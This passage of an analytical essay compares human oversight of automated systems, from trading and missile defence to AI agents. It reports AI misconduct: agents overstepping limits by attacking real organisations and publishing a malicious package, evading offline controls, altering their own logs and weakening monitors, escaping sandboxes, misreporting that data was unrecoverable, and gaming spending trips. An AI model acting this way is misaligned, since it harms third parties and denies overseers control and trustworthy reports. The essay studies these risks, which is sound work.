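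The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and recovered it. If he had believed the agent, he might have permanently lost recoverable data. The agent also said it had deleted the database because it panicked, but its mistake about the recovery is a good reason not to rely on that explanation.

Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its recovery system and working on a mode that lets the agent plan but not act. The separation is the most important change because it does not depend on the agent following instructions.

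### Security tests that reached real companies

AI companies test their models' hacking skills by asking them to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of text. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during such tests. The company later found a fourth incident. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had left the connection open.

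One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into another company's systems but stopped when it concluded that they were real.

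According to Anthropic's more thorough assessment in September, each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a person would have had time to stop it, and speed was not the cause. But nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened and, as in Wiener's bottle factory, people found out too late. Anthropic discovered one incident from January only in August, and the first two victims it reached had not noticed anything.

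Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. The instructions also did not say which systems the models could attack.

In July, Anthropic thought this explained most of what had happened and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, it gave more weight to the models' judgement as a cause. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer instructions might have prevented that incident.

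Anthropic found that the reviewing model in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents disclosed in July. A different monitor, which read the models' written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the attack as only simulated. This supports the decision to withhold an agent's explanations from its reviewer.

Some such cases did not involve a connection left open by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access when the model took unauthorised actions online. In July, OpenAI's models got round the controls that were meant to keep them offline and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road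 ahead* (2026). The controls were too weak, and the models' tendency to get round them was a larger part of the cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) shows that people had time to act in this case too, but did not recognise how serious the warning signs were.

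## What the cases share and where they differ

Traders, missile crews and programmers have all let machines take at least some actions without approving each one. Their situations differ widely, especially in whether it is safe to stop the machine and whether anyone can undo a mistake. The table compares them by the four powers a person can have over a machine: approving single actions, setting limits, stopping the system and correcting harm afterwards.

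| Case | Time before harm | Power lost | Powers kept | What triggers a stop | Safe state? | Can people undo the harm? | Who imposed the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trading firm | Microseconds to minutes | Approval | Limits, stopping | Order size, price or total position | Yes, but the firm keeps what it bought | Rarely | Regulators, though firms choose the numbers |
| A whole stock market | Seconds to minutes | Approval | Limits, stopping, some correction | A price move | A pause, if every exchange joins | Some trades | Regulators and exchanges |
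| Patriot | Seconds to about a minute | Approval, in automatic mode | Limits, stopping | An operator's decision | Only if no real missile is coming | No | The Army, then the Air Force |
| Warships | Seconds to minutes | Approval, in automatic mode | Limits, stopping | The crew's decision | Only if no real missile is coming | No | The Navy and the Pentagon |
| Cyber defence | Seconds to half an hour | Approval of small actions | Limits, stopping, correction | A suspicion score | For a laptop, but often not for a vital service | A false alarm, but not a data theft | Each company and its suppliers |
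| Reactors | Seconds | Approval of shutdown | Limits, manual shutdown, restart | Pressure, power or water level | Yes, if cooling continues | A false trip, but not a melted core | Regulators |
| Trains | Seconds | Approval of emergency braking | Limits, ordinary driving | Speed for the distance left | Usually | No | Legislators and regulators |
| Power grids | A tenth of a second to minutes | Approval of fast disconnections | Limits, slower power cuts, restoration | Current, voltage or frequency | Not for the whole grid | Power returns, but losses remain | Grid operators and regulators |
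| Coding agents | Under a second to hours | Approval, often by the user's choice | Limits, interruption, saved copies | A forbidden command or a reviewing model's refusal | Usually | Mostly | Toolmakers and users |

### Four patterns and their exceptions

People usually give up approval before limits, because approval delays every action and a limit does not. Nuclear launch is an exception, even though a ballistic missile can arrive in 10 to 30 minutes. American law calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and in late 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that AI should never have authority to start a launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. One possible reason for the exception, suggested by former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), is that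 a country confident it could retaliate after a first strike has less need to hurry. People can also restore approval, as the Air Force did when it took away Patriot crews' authority to fire.

Limits tend to follow a costly failure. American market-wide halts came after the crash of 1987, and Congress required automatic train protection only after the Chatsworth collision. But the market access rule came before Knight Capital's loss. States also banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 as a preventive measure (Altmann and Sauer, 2017, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*).

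People left to monitor a machine do poorly, as Bainbridge predicted. Horowitz cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it did not flag, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

Stanislav Petrov did much better in September 1983, when he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow and a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov knew that the system was new, thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense, and called the ground radar stations, which had detected nothing. He reported a malfunction and was right, though he later put the odds at 50/50, as Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours. Petrov could check the warning against radar and had a few minutes to do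 so, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had perhaps a minute and very poor communications. The comparison suggests that a monitor needs a second source of evidence and time to use it, though one success at even odds is not enough to make monitoring a dependable safeguard.

Automatic stops work best when one measured quantity indicates danger, such as the pressure in a reactor or the speed of a train approaching a red signal. A missile battery has to identify objects, and no single measurement is enough to do that. Even a clear measurement does not guarantee that tripping is good for the whole system. Voltage is easy to measure, but in the Iberian blackout, plants that disconnected at high voltage pushed it higher for the rest. An automatic check can also work without a single quantity to measure, as the AI model that reviews Claude Code's actions did when it caught most of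 the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.

### Necessity, competition and convenience

The common claim that a machine must act alone because events move too fast can mean three different things. We can tell them apart by asking what would happen if everyone involved agreed to slow down.

Automation is a **physical necessity** if harm would arrive before a person could act, even if everyone slowed down. It is caused by **competition** if everyone could slow down together without harm, but anyone who did so alone would lose to a rival. It is a matter of **convenience** if one organisation could slow down alone and lose only some time or money.

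| Case | Main cause | Who could slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Relays on power lines | Physical necessity | Nobody |
| Reactor shutdown | Physical necessity | Nobody |
| Emergency braking | Physical necessity, once a driver has missed a signal | Nobody |
| Patriot and naval missile defence | Physical necessity for the defender, created by competition | The attacker, or both sides by treaty |
| Automatic isolation of computers | Competition with intruders | Governments, for their own attacks, but hardly criminals |
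| High-frequency trading, including Knight's | Competition | A regulator that binds every exchange |
| The fund's selling program in the Flash Crash | Convenience | The fund |
| CrowdStrike's release to all customers at once | Mostly convenience | CrowdStrike |
| Coding agents without approval | Convenience, with some competition | Users, employers and toolmakers |

Some of these assignments are debatable. An alert driver usually has time to brake, so railways automated braking partly because drivers are sometimes inattentive. The fund in the Flash Crash had previously made a similar sale much more slowly, although selling that slowly again would have exposed it to further price falls.

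Where physics sets the speed, as in a short circuit, a regulator can require better relays or wider safety margins but cannot restore human approval in the first tenth of a second. If the speed comes from competition, a rule can slow all the rivals together. Batch auctions would do this for traders, and market-wide halts already do it for a few minutes at a time. A company that acts fast only for convenience can slow down without waiting for its competitors, as CrowdStrike did when it began releasing its rapid updates in stages.

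An agreement can sometimes remove the source of a physical necessity, as missile defence shows. According to Altmann and Sauer, fears of accidental nuclear war influenced Cold War decisions to limit missile defences and cut the number of missiles with several warheads. The treaties reduced the pressure to launch quickly, although they did not give a crew more time once a missile was in the air.

Organisations have an interest in describing the other two causes as physical necessity, because they can't be blamed for limits they don't control. *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* argues that the American military's preference for speed is a choice. It traces the preference to Colonel John Boyd, a fighter pilot who taught that the side that decides faster wins, and says officers applied his idea about air combat to networks where hacking is a bigger danger. The article still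 accepts highly automated systems for tasks where speed is critical, but it does not settle which military tasks those are.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Engineers can also give people more time by changing how a system's parts depend on one another. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that in some systems this dependence makes disaster almost unavoidable. Perrow (1999), in *Normal Accidents*, named two properties that make a major accident more likely over time, whatever safety measures people take:

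- **Complexity** means that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see.
- **Tight coupling** means that trouble spreads from one part to the next before anyone can intervene.

Perrow developed the theory after the accident at Three Mile Island. He distrusted backup devices, because each one adds complexity and can encourage people to take more risks.

The Flash Crash and the Iberian blackout fit normal accident theory well, because many programs and devices that each worked correctly combined to make the collapse worse. Knight's loss fits less well, because better management could have prevented it. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory applies to very few accidents and that its terms are too vague to show which ones.

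Other researchers replied to Perrow by studying organisations with long safety records, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They attributed this safety to habits such as constant attention to small failures and deference to the people who know the equipment best. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both sides. Perrow classed nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, but none had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. Mining ranked relatively low on his chart but has always been dangerous. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred how tightly coupled an industry was from a rough idea of how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

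Leveson and colleagues also say that the safe organisations were not tightly coupled in the first place. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, so a controller has time to correct a mistake. Its designers chose this arrangement even though it is somewhat less efficient.

This criticism makes Perrow's ideas more useful, because it treats coupling as something engineers can change. A five-minute trading pause loosens coupling, as does sending an update to 1% of customers first, or setting a relay to tolerate a brief overload. These measures have drawbacks, such as later protection from a new virus or a hotter power line. Perrow's doubts about backups also have some support, since common causes made up nearly all the estimated risk in the American study of reactor trips. But that risk was tiny, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that failure is inevitable.

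### Scharre's flash war

Loosening a system's coupling usually takes an authority over all its parts, such as a stock exchange or a grid operator. Rival armies have none. Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, built a warning on this in *A Million Mistakes a Second*, an article for Foreign Policy (2018). Regulators manage flash crashes with circuit breakers, he wrote, but "battlefields lack these fail-safes". His argument, which he developed further in the 80,000 Hours interview, has four steps:

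1. Each side automates because it fears that the other will react faster.
2. Neither side can test its systems against the enemy's real ones before they meet.
3. The systems respond to each other's responses, and the fighting escalates before commanders understand why.
4. Nobody has the authority to call a halt on both sides.

Altmann and Sauer had made a similar comparison the year before. They imagined two swarms of drones close together during a political crisis. One swarm mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and attacks, and the other fires back before it can be destroyed. Their everyday example was a biology textbook whose price on Amazon rose to $23.7 million because two sellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other. The rise took weeks, and nobody bought the book. They add that during the Cold War, people caught several false alarms of nuclear attack because they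 had minutes or hours to check.

The comparison with markets is strongest in showing that war has no referee to call a halt. It is weaker on speed, because weapons take time to travel and share orders arrive almost instantly. If two sides take turns firing missiles that need ten minutes to arrive, and each commander thinks for five minutes before replying, ten shots take 150 minutes. With software that replies at once, they still take 100 minutes. But if the sides have drones that can reach each other in 30 seconds, automation cuts ten attacks from 55 minutes to five. A flash war is therefore most plausible between forces that are already close together, or in cyberspace.

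A short fight could still affect slower decisions. Horowitz describes how a country that feared losing a conventional war within hours might prepare to launch nuclear weapons on the first warning, or let local commanders launch them. But he also points out that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, armed forces want reliable weapons, and faster detection of missiles could give people more time to think. He thinks there is too little evidence to say whether these factors will outweigh the risks, and expects the most danger where a country is so enthusiastic about a system that it deploys it before it is reliable.

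The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (2026) recounts how Horowitz also reimagined the Cuban missile crisis with American ships programmed to fire on any Soviet vessel that crossed the blockade. If the Soviets believed the ships would fire, they would bear responsibility for starting a war and might be more likely to turn back. But they might also think the Americans were bluffing, and a malfunction could start the war anyway.

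Experiments offer only indirect evidence. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models control eight imaginary countries. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that all five models escalated in some way, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. Those models are now old, and the experiment tested their judgement as governments, not the speed of weapons. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts more instability where fast-moving agents interact, but its main example is again the Flash Crash.

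The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes a treaty that would put a circuit breaker, like those used in trading, in every military AI system. It would combine measures such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fronts and the variety of weapons into one score. If the score rose too quickly, automatic weapons on both sides would pause or scale back while surveillance continued. According to the article, the proposal's weaknesses include that combat has no central control and that an aggressor might gain ground while staying under the threshold.

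Checking compliance would also be difficult. Altmann and Sauer note that a country could change a weapon's software within minutes of an inspection. They suggest sealed recorders that log what the operator and the weapon each did, so investigators could later examine a suspected violation. The recorders could deter cheating but not stop a fight in progress.

Autonomous weapons have moved beyond missile defence since Scharre's article. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in Ukraine, about two years earlier, and that such weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. These attacks confirm that armies will delegate killing to machines. They don't confirm that a flash war will follow, because each was an attack by one side and didn't involve machines escalating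 against each other.

Governments have not created a referee for autonomous weapons either. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" at a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, and that states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal status. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

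### The missing cases

All these cases come from fields that survived their failures and that somebody investigated. This selection could make automatic limits look better than they are. Suppose 20 fields automate with such limits, and five fail so badly that people abandon the technology. Someone who studies only the other 15 may conclude that limits always work, when they were enough in only 15 of the 20.

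The selection can also make automation look worse. Investigators wrote hundreds of pages about the two friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down, but nobody wrote a report on each of the thousands of flights it correctly ignored. The public rarely hears about it when a trading firm's limit blocks a bad order. Near misses are ambiguous evidence. Leveson and colleagues mention a collection of narrow escapes with nuclear weapons that could be evidence of either luck or effective safeguards.

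Researchers studying trading races in London overcame a similar problem by obtaining records of the failed attempts. Few other fields keep such complete records. American nuclear plants come fairly close because they must analyse every unplanned shutdown, including false trips. Evidence about how often automatic controls work is therefore better for reactors than for weapons or coding agents. Armies keep much of the record on weapons secret, and much of the evidence on coding agents comes from the companies that sell them.

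## Whether the same limits would hold for general-purpose AI

Most automation that people have kept within limits was easier to control because it had at least one of these advantages: a short list of possible actions, a measurable sign of danger, a safe state, a single gateway, a regulator with authority, or a machine that took no account of its own shutdown. A general-purpose AI agent has fewer of them, though how many depends partly on the job.

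Suppose a bicycle manufacturer hands its purchasing to an AI agent. The company spends £10 million a month, or about £500,000 each working day. The agent checks stock, finds suppliers, negotiates by e-mail, signs contracts and pays invoices.

### Writing a trip for a purchasing agent

The obvious automatic trip stops the agent when it spends more than £1 million in a day, twice the usual amount.

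| What the agent does | Spending that day | Cost to the company | Does the trip stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a £10,000 order every second | £1 million within 100 seconds | Up to £1 million | Yes |
| Buys £1.2 million of tyres before a price rise | £1.7 million | None, it saves money | Yes, wrongly |
| Pays a fraudster's £90,000 invoice | About £500,000 | £90,000 | No |
| Pays 5% too much for everything | £525,000 | £500,000 a month | No |
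| Signs a three-year contract for useless software at £20,000 a month | About £500,000 | £720,000 | No |
| Forgets to order £2,000 of brake cables | £498,000 | £400,000 for each day the factory stands idle | No |
| Buys cheaper bolts that crack | Slightly less than usual | Injuries and a recall | No |

The trip works well against a runaway fault like Knight Capital's. The company could add rules for the other cases, but each has gaps too. A rule that blocks any price more than 10% above the last one paid would catch a sudden overcharge, but it would miss a supplier who raised prices by 2% a month and was charging 27% more after a year. Comparing prices with a fixed list from January would catch that supplier but cause false trips whenever inflation was high. No rule about money would catch the bolts, or an e-mail that revealed one supplier's prices to another.

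Extra rules also mean more false trips. If the company has 30 rules and each wrongly blocks one order in 1,000, together they wrongly block about 3% of orders. With 2,000 orders a month, a human buyer would have about three blocked orders a day, few enough to check properly. But if the company applied the rules to all 100,000 of the agent's monthly actions, including every e-mail and web search, the buyer would face about 150 requests a day and would probably start approving them out of habit, as many programmers did. The company would do better to apply the rules to actions that send money or signed contracts out of the firm, and use a reviewing model for the rest.

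The company could also restrict the agent to paying approved suppliers and signing standard contracts, which would stop the fraud and perhaps the software deal. But each restriction gives up some of the benefit of a general-purpose agent, much of which comes from finding new suppliers and negotiating unusual terms.

### Stopping the agent, and who else could

Purchasing has a safe state for as long as the stock lasts. If the company holds five days' worth of parts, it can switch the agent off and keep making bicycles while its staff investigate. That stock is worth £2.5 million, and holding it costs 8% of its value a year, or £200,000. A rival with one day's stock saves £160,000 a year but has much less time to deal with a fault. The company also needs staff who can still do the buying, because without them the five days' stock only postpones the shortage.

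A company's bank account can serve as a single gateway for its payments, as an exchange does for share orders, but AI agents in general have no such gateway. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off one customer or all of them at once. But if thousands of manufacturers relied on that model, cutting them all off would stop their purchasing on the same day, much as CrowdStrike's update stopped computers at many companies at once.

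Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so nobody can cut off access to it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For those tasks, a safeguard that exists only on the leading companies' own services covers a new capability for about half a year before open-weight models match it.

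Regulators have less authority over general-purpose AI than the SEC has over brokers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers, though its work could later inform formal standards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the US government be able to block both the release of a dangerous model and its use inside the company that made it. His essay sets out principles for a possible law, which would cover the developers of the most powerful models, but the bicycle company would still choose its own limits.

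The most serious difference is that an agent can change its behaviour to avoid the trip, whereas a reactor does not lower its pressure reading to avoid a shutdown. If the trip blocks the £1.2 million tyre order, the agent may place three orders of £400,000 on different days, so daily spending never reaches £1 million. A human buyer might do the same with no bad intent, but the daily total then no longer measures what the company wanted it to. Hiding the threshold would help only until the agent worked it out from which orders were refused.

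According to Ifeng (凤凰网), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI reported that agents using its model GPT-6 Astra had tried to alter their own activity records and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their written reasoning still showed what they were doing. There is no remedy for an agent that works around its controls as simple as buying stock or passing a law to create a regulator.

### Selection among agents

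A company that starts with good limits might loosen them to keep up with its rivals. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will act on AI agents as natural selection acts on animals. Selection requires that agents differ, that new agents inherit traits from older ones, and that some traits spread better than others. Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three conditions because companies will give agents different goals and constraints and copy the ones that do best.

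An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will do better whenever breaking the law is an advantage. People will check an agent's work carefully at first, but after months without having to correct it, they will remove oversight for the sake of efficiency. Agents that want to keep running may eventually persuade their owners that an off-switch is an unnecessary risk.

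Hendrycks calls this scenario hypothetical and speculative. How quickly it could happen depends on how the successful agents spread. If companies with loosely limited agents held 10% of the bicycle market and grew 2% a year faster than the others, they would need about 111 years to reach half the market. At 20% a year faster, they would need 12 years. Selection through growth alone is therefore slow, but other companies could copy the looser settings in an afternoon. Hendrycks most emphasises short generations, since AI systems might one day produce their own successors within minutes.

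Selection can also favour caution. A trading firm loses its own money when its limits fail, often on the same day, so it has good reason to keep them. A purchasing agent that misleads suppliers may profit for years before anyone finds out, while the suppliers bear the loss. Hendrycks's argument is strongest where the harm done by a company's agents falls on others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, concludes more cautiously that people may find it difficult to keep control of competing AIs in the long run.

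### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) also expect people to lose control, but they don't assume that any agent seeks power. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need human work. Pay for work has made up about 60% of America's GDP for over a century, and it gives people much of their influence over what companies produce.

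If AI takes over the work, companies that keep strict human oversight lose to those that give it up, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to listen to its citizens. Companies that profit from AI can also use their money to influence laws that might restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping this process.

On this account, the bicycle company's kill switch might work perfectly and still be of little use. If its suppliers and customers also rely on agents that need replies within seconds, switching off its own agent disrupts its business more every year, and fewer people are left who can do the work by hand.

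The history of trading supports part of the argument. Firms stopped approving orders because slower firms would have lost, but they kept automatic limits, which regulators required. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those regulators worked for governments that still depended on people. None of the older cases can show what happens when that dependence ends. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

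### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect companies to be more careful, giving an AI agent important decisions only after it has handled minor ones reliably. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before letting it run a factory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they also argued that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rearrange their work before they can make good use of it.

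Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without approving its every action or building a model that perfectly shares human values. They recommend measures in between, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and circuit breakers. They also think reckless companies often lose out in the market. Uber and Cruise both gave up on self-driving taxis after serious accidents, while Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept going.

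The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in 2025 that AI was already spreading much faster than older technologies, partly because workers could start using it without waiting for their employers. The use of coding agents fits this argument fairly well, since many programmers switched off the approval step on their own initiative. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because the toolmakers soon added other controls.

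Narayanan and Kapoor later explained that by "normal" they did not mean mundane or predictable. In a joint article in November 2025, they and several of their critics agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. That concession matters more now because AI has advanced quickly since then.

The remaining disagreement is largely about whether good behaviour in small jobs predicts good behaviour in large ones. It does for a robot that takes orders too literally, because the robot makes the same mistake in both, but it may not for an agent that can tell a trial from the real job. Ifeng reported that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This makes a clean record in trials less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that the model behaved better as a result.

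### Fast and still stoppable

Higher speed adds much more work to approving an agent's actions than to maintaining the ability to stop it. If a person spent 15 seconds approving each of the purchasing agent's 100,000 monthly actions, the work would take about 417 hours a month, or between two and three full-time jobs. With ten times as many actions, it would take about 26 full-time jobs. A kill switch requires roughly the same resources at any speed, because the company needs only someone on call, a regular test and a way to buy parts by hand.

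A rival that drops human approval therefore saves more as agents get faster, but it gains almost nothing extra by removing the kill switch. Faster agents also do more damage before they are stopped, but the £1 million trip limit caps the damage from a repeated order.

Pressure to cut other costs does threaten human correction. The company can save £160,000 a year by cutting its stock, and more by dismissing its buyers. Either cut would leave the kill switch in place but make it much harder to use. Both would look like ordinary cost-cutting, so nobody would have to argue against human control to get them approved.

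Correction also means changing an agent that has gone wrong, which a company may not be able to do alone. Suppose the agent keeps favouring one supplier for no good reason. The company can stop it or add a rule, but if it rents the model, only the developer can retrain it. Retraining takes longer than adding a rule and may change how the model behaves for every other customer. A developer under pressure from rivals has reason to fix the symptom and leave the cause.

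### Knowing when to stop

Wiener pointed out in 1960 that a way to stop a machine is of little use to someone who does not know when to use it. More time would not help a person who could not understand what an AI agent was doing. Developers increasingly use a second AI model to monitor the first, as in Claude Code. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

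In December 2026 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported AISI's results from testing models before release. Many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Ifeng gives two of the measurements:

| | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without written working, by the time a strong student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
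| Attempts to escape the weakest simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2), 32% (a newer, unnamed model) |

The escape figures look worse than they are. The researchers had told the models to try, the monitor saw only their actions and not their reasoning, and they tested a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The 45% also leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused. Counting those, about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape:

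*36% of runs attempted × 45% ≈ 16%*

The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. That result is reassuring about elaborate plots but much less so about purchasing, where an agent could do serious harm by changing one supplier's bank details.

Even a poor monitor can be useful against repeated misbehaviour. If it misses half of an agent's harmful actions, and the misses are independent, it has only about a 3% chance of missing five in a row. But if the agent has found a trick the monitor does not recognise, that trick may work all five times.

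Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal plans that its actions do not. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the reasoning monitor it now uses, if it had been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face. The company had the monitor but had not yet turned it on for those tests.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning may become less effective as models improve. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better initial training helps a model reason without writing its steps down, and that later training can give it more control over what it writes. Their measures of both abilities are imperfect, but they conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. AISI found that recent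 models were better at leaving out specified content when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

A regulator could forbid switching off human approval, but monitoring can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it, as a side effect of building more capable models. This seems a bigger danger to people's ability to correct AI than speed is, because every developer wants its models to reason better.

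Developers are looking inside models to try to make up for the oversight they may lose. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's researchers have moved towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months, partly because they expect reading outputs and written reasoning to catch fewer problems. Some of their tools translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in production. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

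So the power to stop an agent is still of some use today. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. In several of the 2026 security incidents, staff would have had hours to intervene if anyone had been watching. But AISI sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself, and the methods that could replace written reasoning are not ready.

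### Six weeks' delay

People can still approve decisions that are rare and slow, such as whether to restart a reactor or start training a new AI model. Whether developers will accept a delay before training is a fair test of how much human oversight competition allows.

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop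 more capable ones.

The AI Futures Project estimated how much these measures would slow AI down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's median estimates, which are very uncertain:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| A 14-day wait, kept up as AI speeds up research | About 2 weeks before AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks before nearly all white-collar work is |
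| A 60- to 90-day wait for each improved model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week postponement causes a delay of only two or three days, about 5% to 7% of the time waited, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The estimate does not measure what Anthropic gained in security and alignment, which was the purpose of waiting.

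Anthropic's decision is still evidence that a company in a close race can sometimes wait. Railways installed automatic train protection only after Congress forced them to, whereas Anthropic acted without a law and, by its own account, without an accident. It also had other reasons to act, since Amodei believes that visible caution attracts staff and pushes competitors to follow. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a longer pause, when the institute stopped its riskiest cybersecurity tests after agents acted against real people. It resumed most testing around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring. But AISI is a government body and has no competitors to overtake it.

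A company acting alone cannot keep postponing for long. Two more six-week postponements would use up a three-month lead if its rivals kept going at full speed. Amodei, who had already called for a slowdown in September (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), therefore wants a law. He suggests that every frontier developer initially wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and that an agency be able to extend the wait. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

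Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. An American law would not make any American developer fall behind another. But Lifland estimates that it could delay the automation of most white-collar work by up to five months, and Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.
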